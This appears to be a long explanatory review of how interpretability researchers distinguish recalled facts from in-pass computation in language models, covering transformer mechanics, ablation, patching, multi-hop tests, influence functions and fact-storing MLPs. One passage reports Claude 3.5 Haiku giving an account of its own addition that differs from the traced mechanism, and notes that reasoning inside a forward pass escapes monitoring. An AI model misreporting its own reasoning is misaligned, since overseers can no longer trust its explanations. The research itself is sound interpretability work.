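# Recalled facts and single-pass computation in language models: how to tell them apart, trace them and check the explanation

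## How a language model produces one word, and what counts as recall or computation

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model runs once for each token it writes, and each new token is added to the text before the next run. Some of the output relies on facts stored in the network during training, and some is computed during the run. Telling the two apart is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks.

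Most well-known models share a broad design called the decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent models. A forward pass is one run of the text through all the layers of such a network, and it produces a prediction for a single next token.

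### From tokens to a prediction

Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Layers never overwrite earlier contributions, but a later layer can cancel one by adding its negative.

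After $L$ layers, the vector at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h}\text{Attn}^{l,h} + \text{MLP}^{l}\Big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the token's embedding, $\text{Attn}^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\text{MLP}^{l}$ is the output of that layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that these parts pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream. This matters for tracing an answer because if a late layer uses the fact that Jordan played basketball, either an earlier part must have written that fact into the stream or the late layer must supply it from its own weights.

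Attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that which positions a head copies from and what it copies are determined separately. The head assigns a share of attention to the current position and each earlier one, with the shares adding up to one, and these set how much it copies from each position. To produce what it copies, the head multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix. It then adds the results, weighted by the attention shares, to the stream at the current position. On the example prompt, a head at the final token "of" might put most of its attention on "Jordan" and copy any information about sport from that position's vector.

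An MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It transforms each position's vector on its own, through a large set of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over those neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

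Neuron $u$ has an input vector $w^{\text{in}}_u$, which determines what the neuron responds to, and an output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$, which it adds to the stream. The dot product of the input vector and the current vector $x$ measures how strongly they match. The function $g$ suppresses negative matches, and the result is the neuron's activation, $n_u$. The activation scales the output vector, so the prompt changes only how much of that vector the neuron adds.

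As a toy example of the formula, suppose one neuron adds up the signals "first name Michael" and "surname Jordan", each worth 1 when present, and subtracts a constant 1 (a bias, which the formula leaves out). Its activation is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or any other Jordan. If its output vector points in the direction that stands for "plays basketball", the neuron adds that fact to the stream exactly when the full name appears. Mechanisms in real networks are rarely this simple.

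At the last position, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector per token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the score for "basketball" is also a sum, with one term for every head, one for every neuron and one for the original embedding. An analyst can list the terms and see which are large, a method Ferrando and colleagues call direct logit attribution. It measures only direct contributions to the score, so a neuron that only feeds a later layer will have a term at or near zero. The model also rescales the stream before each part reads it, so the split into terms is exact only if the analyst treats the scale as a constant.

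### What "stored" and "computed" mean

The numbers in these formulas are either weights or activations. Weights, also called parameters, are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. They include the embedding table, the matrices of the attention heads, and the input and output vectors of every neuron. Activations are the numbers the model computes each time it runs, such as $n_u$, the shares of attention and the residual stream.

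A language model's weights hold the link between Michael Jordan and basketball even while the model is translating a French recipe. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) compares this link to a standing disposition, which becomes active only when the right trigger arrives. As a first definition, the model recalls a stored answer to the extent that its weights hold an association for that particular question, and computes an answer to the extent that the forward pass builds it from other values, using a procedure that would also give correct answers to questions absent from the training text.

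Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a related distinction between tasks in a series of posts on how language models recall facts. In a pure memorisation task, known examples don't help with new ones beyond base rates. The team's example is that knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalisation task, examples reveal rules that apply to new cases. This distinction classifies tasks but doesn't establish how a network solves them, because a network can memorise answers that it could have worked out.

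Three prompts show how the definitions apply.

Completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is close to pure recall, because the answer isn't in the prompt and no rule leads from the name to the sport. The model still has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person and bring the sport to the position where it makes the prediction. A model with no stored fact about Jordan could still guess from the general pattern of athletes' names, which would count as computation even though the method is poor.

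A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The computation is the chaining, where the result of the first lookup becomes the input to the second. Alternatively, the model could use a single stored association from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", perhaps because similar sentences occurred in the training text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a two-step route and a shortcut operating at the same time.

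A large network could store the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a correct answer to "36+59=" is no evidence that the network computed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit, which together give 95. The last-digit path relies on a memorised table whose entries include "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". The computation therefore includes recall, much as a schoolchild's long addition does.

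### Why the line is not sharp

A language model recalls a fact by multiplying and adding, and all its calculations use weights that training produced, so recall and computation are hard to separate. Beckmann points out that even the basic operation of these networks, multiplying a vector by a matrix, can be described in two ways with the same arithmetic. In the column-by-column description, each output measures how well the input fits a pattern, which sounds like computation. In the row-by-row description, each input feature (a property that the network represents) calls up a stored row of numbers in proportion to its strength, and the rows are added together, which sounds like recall.

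Beckmann proposes a ratio for distinguishing recall from computation. For each output feature, it is the largest incoming weight divided by the sum of all incoming weights, ignoring signs. If the weights are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.9. A single input dominates, so "recall" seems apt. Four equal weights give 0.25, which suggests that the network is combining evidence. Beckmann reports no measurements of this ratio, and using it requires identifying the features first, which is itself a hard problem.

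Google DeepMind's team notes that a lookup table can completely describe any neuron on a finite set of inputs by listing its output for each one, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Because this works even for neurons that follow general rules, the existence of a table doesn't show that a neuron is memorising. The difference is whether a shorter, more useful description also exists. A neuron that detects vertical edges in images has one, while a neuron that helps to memorise arbitrary facts may not.

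Many real tasks fall between recall and computation. English plurals mostly follow a rule, but "children" has to be memorised. Even an athlete's sport is not quite arbitrary given the name. The DeepMind team studied 1,500 athletes in the model Pythia 2.8B and could predict the sport from the last piece of the name alone somewhat better than by an uninformed guess.

Recall and computation can also depend on each other within a single answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 0.25% of the 16 million possible pairs. In 5% of the training examples they replaced the sum with a wrong one, changing every digit so that partial addition could not produce it. The trained model added unseen numbers almost perfectly and also reproduced nearly all the false sums, so it must have computed the correct sums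 and recalled the false ones. To see how it produced the false sums, the researchers applied its final scoring step to its intermediate layers, a technique known as the logit lens, and checked the first digit of the answer. At layer 2, about 50% of the corrupted examples showed the correct digit and only about 10% the memorised one. At layer 3 the figures were roughly 0% and 100%, which shows that the model had worked towards the right sum before producing the wrong one.

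Their second task required two steps, as in "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and again included some false answers for the model to memorise. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor from the model's internal state, the model got worse at recalling the false answers, even though repeating a memorised answer doesn't require knowing who the mentor is. It got worse still at deriving the true ones. These networks were tiny and each learned a single synthetic task, so a model trained on a large part of the internet may work differently. But the results show that recall doesn't always bypass computation.

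It is unsettled whether large models use separate machinery for recall and computation. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) treats this as an open question. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in the model's internal state can separate reasoning prompts from factual ones. But the internal state might differ between the two kinds of prompt even if the same parts of the model answer both. It is safer to ask about each step of an answer separately, and to allow that a step may involve some recall and some computation.

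### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

In large language models, neurons that each match one feature of the input seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). This makes stored facts harder to find. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

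A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, so only two features fit without overlap. Five features, A to E, can still share the plane if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the current vector with that feature's direction. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only A's reading above zero.

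The same filter gives the wrong answer when A and C are present together. Each of them then reads 0.19, while B, which is absent, reads 0.62, so the filter passes only B. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent and few occur at once. Elhage and colleagues found this when they trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but began to store more than two when they were sparse. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for an enormous number of directions whose overlaps are far smaller than 0.31.

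The same picture also explains how neurons can be polysemantic. If a neuron measures the horizontal axis and A points along it, the neuron responds strongly to A and weakly to B and E, even if the three features have nothing in common. But superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity. Two features in two dimensions have enough room to be at right angles to each other, yet if both are turned 45 degrees from the axes, each neuron still responds to both. Researchers still dispute how well superposition describes real language models.

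Weights can still store facts because, as Beckmann notes, a matrix can link one direction to another as easily as it links one neuron to another. But a single fact may then be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps store many other facts.

### Ablation, activation patching and probes

Ablation switches off a part of the model to see what changes. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero. Others replace it with its average over many prompts, or add noise. If the model stops producing "basketball" when a head is ablated, that head probably mattered. Ferrando and colleagues describe two standard reasons for caution. Zeros and noise can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to the part's role. Later parts also sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes an important part look unnecessary.

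Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose we run the model on "the capital of the state containing Oakland" and save the activation of one part. We then run it on "the capital of the state containing Dallas" with the saved activation substituted for the original. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that part carried information about the state. Patching is a more specific test than ablation because we can predict the new answer, not just that the model will do worse. It still depends on choosing two prompts that differ in the property being studied and in little else.

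A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, for example an athlete's sport from the residual stream at the last name token. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

### What an explanation has to provide

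*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding how a network reaches its decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. The paper divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues broke the network up with a transcoder, a trained substitute for the MLP layers, and described the route to the answer in an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which. They then tested the description on the original model by suppressing the features for Texas and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". An explanation is a hypothesis until it has been tested. An explanation of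 where an answer came from also has to name the facts the model recalled, the steps that combined them, and any shortcut that ran in parallel.

Developers need to distinguish recall from computation because the same mistake can have different causes. A model that gives Houston as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have stored the wrong capital for Texas, or it may have stored correctly that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital, but failed to combine the two facts. Correcting a stored fact would not fix the second fault. Auditors more often worry that a model got a high score on a reasoning test by matching familiar patterns, which fail when the questions change. They may also need to know whether a model made up a phone number or reproduced someone's real number from its training text.

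Safety researchers want to monitor models for dangerous reasoning, but some of that reasoning may happen within a forward pass, which leaves no written record. Asking the model to explain its reasoning is unreliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the mechanism they had traced inside the model combined the rough estimate with the last-digit table.

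## Telling whether an answer was recalled or computed

A model's own account of how it reached an answer is unreliable, so an investigator needs other evidence. The easiest tests to run compare the answers the model gives to carefully chosen questions. Others require training the model on new facts, searching its training text or changing its weights.

### Changing the question

The simplest test is to ask something that the training text can't have contained. A model that correctly adds two 30-digit numbers hasn't stored the sum, because there are about $10^{60}$ such pairs. It may still have stored the sums of single digits, so the test rules out recall of the whole answer but not of its parts.

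For a word problem, the investigator can keep the steps and change the numbers. If the new numbers are no harder to work with, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on familiar versions of the problem. The investigator can also reverse a fact. *Beyond Fixed Directions* cites a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models which learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", as if they had stored the fact in only one direction.

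It is hard to be sure that a question is new to a model trained on trillions of tokens. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) points out that training text often includes questions from common benchmarks. Reworded copies can also affect scores, and they escape filters that look for matching phrases.

A model could also answer a multi-hop question, which is meant to require chaining two or more facts, without chaining them. Suppose it has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to work out the year first, and researchers call this intermediate answer, 1984, the bridge entity. But it could answer correctly without using 1984, either because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur together or because the United States is a good guess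 for any question about host countries.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that blocks both shortcuts. They generated about 100,000 questions from pairs of facts in the database Wikidata. They then dropped every question whose first and last entities appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text. They also dropped questions where the bridge could be guessed from a name, as the United States can be from "University of Washington". After they removed some questions of the most common types, 7,232 remained.

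During testing, the researchers removed the specific person or place from each question ("In the year the person was born...") and discarded the question if the model still got it right. They scored a model only on questions for which it knew both facts individually, and excluded answers in which it wrote the bridge entity first.

The results for 41 models depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the facts correctly 82.6% of the time and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, the rates were 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores of 8.4% and 7.6% mostly reflect the year questions, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, so the high figures come from a small sample. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text presents facts about countries together more often. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it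 combined 92.8% of all the pairs.

The models appeared to combine facts roughly three times as often on a similar set of questions without this filtering.

A correct answer on this test is good evidence of chaining but not proof, because the 4.8 billion documents only stand in for the models' actual training text. For the country questions, the researchers also removed pairs that appeared together in Google search results, and the scores stayed high. They could check one model, OLMo 7B, against its full training text. Among 110 suitable questions for which it could recall both facts at some point in training, it chained them in 13, and in 12 of those it could recall the single facts before it could chain them.

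A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a model that can chain facts in general may still fail on a particular pair. These models date from 2024, and a later section covers what newer ones can do in one forward pass.

### Planting invented facts

An investigator who can train the model further can teach it invented facts, and so know what it has read about them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models pairs of facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") so that the models could learn to chain facts. They held back the combined questions for the other 243 pairs and used them as the test.

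Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored no better than chance. The researchers could also measure the probability that the two open models assigned to the right answer, and it was no higher than for an answer taken at random from another question.

The outcome changed when only one of the two facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the invented fact over 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the combined question correctly about 20% of the time without writing out the steps. No text had linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so a stored link between them can't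 explain the correct answers.

A model may fail a multi-hop question because it doesn't know one of the facts, because it can't chain facts in a single pass at all, or because it stored a fact in a form it can't use for chaining. In these experiments, the single-fact questions rule out the first reason and the success with Scala rules out the second, which leaves the third.

The model may have failed because it stored the two facts in the wrong order. A forward pass runs through the layers only once, so the model must look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues forced this order by training the first facts into the first 12 layers and the second facts into the next 12, but the model still failed. Putting both facts in the same training document helped, but success there is weaker evidence of chaining because the model could learn a direct link from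 Russ to Showing.

Later work has found two causes that seem to apply to different cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up symbols. It learned to chain new pairs of facts only if the second fact had already served as the second step in some training example. When a fact is learned only on its own, the lower layers produce the answer and the upper layers pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from an intermediate result. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, similarly found that standard transformers trained to predict every token answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had been absent from the two-hop training examples.

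This would explain Balesni and colleagues' main contrast. Facts about Scala probably appeared as second steps somewhere in the model's training text, but Hay's birthplace never did.

It doesn't explain why the model succeeded only 20% of the time with Scala. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) studied this kind of case by teaching models that a person had changed citizenship, say to Japan, and asking for the head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new fact but answered only about 30% of such questions correctly. Shi then replaced the activation at the words referring to the person's country with the one the model produces when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence (activation patching). Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28%, depending on how Shi had taught the fact, to about 55%, slightly above the 51% the model achieved on the same chains with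 its original facts. Patching in the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

The model in Shi's experiment could therefore still chain facts. Training had taught it to output "Japan" but not to represent Japan where the second lookup could use it. So if a model fails to reason over planted facts, that doesn't prove it can't reason over facts it learned in ordinary training.

### Searching the training text

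With access to the training text, an investigator can ask which documents an answer depends on. The direct way is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but this is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

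Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on document $x$, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, and $f$ is the log-probability of the answer. The two gradients describe how small changes in the weights $\theta$ affect each quantity. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for how much each change would raise the loss on the rest of the training text. A high score means the document made the answer more likely.

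Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points or simple equations.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. These low figures weren't simply due to answers missing from the sample, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in it that contained intermediate results but had little influence.

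The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a method. Text or code explaining how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such pattern.

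These results are evidence that the models learned procedures, but the models wrote out their steps, so the study provides little evidence about reasoning within a single pass. The 5 million documents are also a small part of the training text, and the decisive ones could be missing. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. Ranking the full training text for one question would take about as much computing as training the model.

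### Removing rarely used weights

A fourth approach changes the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for weights used for memorisation without first specifying what the model had memorised. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

Curvature is high for a single memorised passage, because a small change to the right weights ruins the recitation. But each memorised passage depends on its own weight directions, which hardly matter to any other text, so curvature along them is low when averaged over many texts. Average curvature is higher along directions that support grammar or logic, because each of them matters a little to a great many texts.

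The researchers estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. For a weight matrix $W$, they recorded the activations entering it and the gradients of the loss at its output. They then rewrote the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Each piece reads the input along direction $v_j$ and writes to the output along direction $u_i$. $\mu_j$ measures how strongly typical inputs use the reading direction, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the loss depends on the writing direction. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in the MLPs of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers.

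The edit affected different abilities to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Facts from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Comparing the two kinds of factual question is especially useful because the subject matter stays fairly constant. On the trivia test TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 78% to 65% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76% to 72% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. Among facts recalled from memory, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It dropped by 78% for companies' chief executives but barely changed for countries' largest cities.

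Low curvature shows that few texts use a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction holds memorised content. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that a precise but rarely used mechanism could have equally low curvature. They also needed known examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

The method also does not classify individual answers. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar limit in image generators, where a related measure of curvature tracked how much a model had memorised overall but was poor at predicting which individual images it had memorised.

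### Do recall and reasoning use different layers?

If recall and reasoning took place in different layers, an investigator could tell them apart by checking which layers an answer depends on. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) claims that recall happens mainly in early and middle layers and reasoning in later ones. In its main experiment, switching off the parts associated with recall lowered factual accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Switching off the parts associated with reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and factual accuracy by 3%.

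The evidence is thin. The study used 60 prompts, half for each ability, so a 15% drop amounts to at most four or five questions. The abstract refers to three families of models, but the setup describes only Qwen2.5-7B, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral for future work. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, while layer 25 favoured recall, which contradicts the paper's summary.

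The prompts may account for some of the differences. Many of the reasoning tasks were puzzles about the grammar of unfamiliar languages, with example sentences supplied, while a typical recall question was "What is the capital of France?" About three-quarters of the attention heads behaved differently on the two sets, as one might expect with such different-looking texts.

Other results are also evidence against a clean division between recall and reasoning by layer depth. Merullo and colleagues edited layers about three-quarters of the way through OLMo-2, where the 2025 claim would place reasoning. The edits disrupted recitation and factual recall, but logical reasoning survived.

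Reasoning depends on recall when the question requires stored facts. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) identified the neurons that contributed most to each fact in a two-hop question. In Mistral-7B, switching off the neurons for both facts made 77% of the previously correct answers wrong, compared with 9% for the same number of random neurons. Switching off only the neurons for the first fact made 32% wrong. This dependence did not show up in the grammar puzzles because they supplied the information needed to solve them.

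The selective damage is still some evidence that the two abilities use partly different components. But it doesn't justify concluding that the model reasoned out an answer just because the answer depended on a late layer.

### Arithmetic and other mixed cases

Arithmetic involves both recall and computation. After Merullo and colleagues' edit, OLMo-2 worked through a word problem about sheep using the same written steps as before. It correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explanation of the method by Goodfire, the interpretability company where the researchers work, compares this to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

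The last-digit table in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a mechanism of this kind, and a later section describes other arithmetic shortcuts. But the loss of accuracy alone doesn't show that OLMo-2 used a table. A precise procedure used only for arithmetic would also lie in low-curvature directions, so removing those directions would cause the same mistakes.

Ruis and colleagues found that documents containing the answers had little influence on arithmetic, but this doesn't rule out a memorised table. A model could learn that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 from thousands of documents, none of which matters much on its own, and an influence test would then find no source for the answer. To find out whether a calculation relies on a memorised table, an investigator has to trace it inside the model and identify which of its steps are lookups.

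## How weights can store facts, and how many they hold

A language model can look up a fact only if its weights store that fact. Researchers have mostly searched for stored facts in the MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

### MLP layers as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that each neuron in an MLP layer works like one entry in a memory. The neuron's input vector is the key, which matches some pattern in the text so far, and its output vector is the value.

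"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined what activates individual neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated it most. They found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. In lower layers, the passages often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In upper layers, they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

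The researchers then treated each value as a prediction by comparing it with the model's stored vector for every token. In the upper layers, the highest-scoring token matched the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly at most 3.5% of the time, but random guessing would match only 0.0004% of the time.

Geva and colleagues also found that a layer's output usually blends the contributions of many neurons. A typical passage activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction. Most of the patterns that the students found, such as "ends with a time range", aren't facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value account as one interpretation of these layers. A later section covers attempts to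 read facts from individual neurons.

### Many facts in one matrix

A single matrix can store far more facts than it has rows or columns, if the facts share its weights. Suppose the vector $k_i$ stands for a question, such as "Michael Jordan, sport", and $v_i$ stands for its answer. A linear associative memory stores $N$ such pairs by multiplying each value by its key and adding up the results:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

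Each product $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is a full matrix, so every fact contributes to every weight. To look up fact $j$, the model multiplies $W$ by the key $k_j$. If all the keys have length 1, the result is

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The result is the right value plus a small amount of every other value, in proportion to how much that value's key overlaps with $k_j$. The model then scores each candidate value by its dot product with this result and picks the one with the highest score.

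The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, and is as likely to be negative as positive. Each unwanted fact adds the product of two such dot products, with a magnitude of about 0.001, to a score. These contributions mostly cancel, so $N$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt{N} \times 0.001$.

With 10,000 facts, the noise in each score is about 0.1. The highest score among the nearly 10,000 wrong answers is about four times that, or 0.4, well below the right answer's score of about 1. With 100,000 facts, the noise is about 0.3 and the highest score for a wrong answer is about 1.4, so the memory returns a wrong answer roughly nine times out of ten.

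Even with 10,000 facts, the noise in the vector the matrix returns is about three times as long as the right value. Recall still works because the noise points in no particular direction, so little of it lies along any one value.

With $N$ facts stored in $d$ dimensions, the noise is about $\sqrt{N}/d$, so it stays the same if $N$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions quadruples the weights and allows about four times as many facts. Perpendicular keys would remove the noise, but only 1,000 of them fit in 1,000 dimensions. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that capacity grows in proportion to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that no two keys share a value. If many do, as when thousands of athletes play basketball, the capacity of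 a plain matrix can fall to about $d$.

Nichani and colleagues proved a similar result for an MLP with $m$ neurons, which can store a number of facts roughly proportional to $m \times d$, and therefore to its number of weights. Doubling the number of dimensions in the residual stream therefore doubles the capacity without adding neurons. When they trained small networks and recorded how many associations each could recall with 99% accuracy, the results followed both predictions.

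They also studied a one-layer transformer that had to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and then give the answer. They proved that it can answer every question if either its attention heads or its MLP has enough weights, so facts don't have to be in the MLP. In a simplified version of this model, training passed through a stage in which the answer depended only on the relation. Asked when someone was born, a model at that stage would give a plausible year that didn't depend on the person.

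### Building a fact-storing MLP by hand

These constructions show that shared weights can store many facts, but they use more weights than necessary. Choosing one of 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits, so 1,000 such facts take 10,000 bits. In general, $K$ facts, each with $V$ possible values, take $K \log_2 V$ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to $K \log V$.

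In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) designed MLPs whose size grows at this minimum rate. They calculated the weights in two stages, without training.

They first gave each value a short code by multiplying a target vector for that value by a random matrix. Random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so the codes remain distinguishable even when much shorter than the originals. The length they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. The last layer of the MLP, the decoder, uses the same random matrix to expand a code into a full-length vector that matches the right value better than it matches any other.

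The rest of the MLP, the encoder, turns each key into the right code. Dugan and colleagues set some of its weights at random. For each number in the code, they then wrote one linear equation per key, requiring the network to output that number for that key, and solved the equations for the remaining weights. A solution exists for almost any set of keys if there are at least as many unknown weights as keys. Each number in the code takes about two weights per key, which gives a total proportional to $K \log V$.

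In tests, these MLPs needed 5–150 times fewer weights than those of Nichani and colleagues. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer weights than these, though their size grew with the number of facts at the same rate. The gap shrank to a factor of about four when gradient descent found the encoder and the decoder separately. An encoder and decoder are therefore enough to explain how efficiently capacity grows, but the matching growth rate doesn't prove that trained MLPs work this way.

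The required MLP size also depends on how tightly the value vectors cluster. Dugan and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call decodability, which predicted the size of both constructed and trained MLPs with $R^2$ above 0.97. Spreading the value vectors apart let an MLP store more facts but made the MLP harder for the rest of a transformer to use. Small changes in the MLP's input then caused larger changes in its output.

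*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a less technical account of the work by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, lists the changes that made a one-layer transformer rely on such an MLP. Among other things, the researchers removed the residual connections and froze some of the attention weights, because the transformer could otherwise memorise the facts outside the MLP. They could then replace a trained MLP with one that held different facts, and the transformer immediately gave the new answers. Its loss on other tokens rose by less than 3%. Here the facts had a single location, but it was a whole MLP, and the researchers had altered the network to keep facts out of everything else.

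### When the embeddings hold the facts

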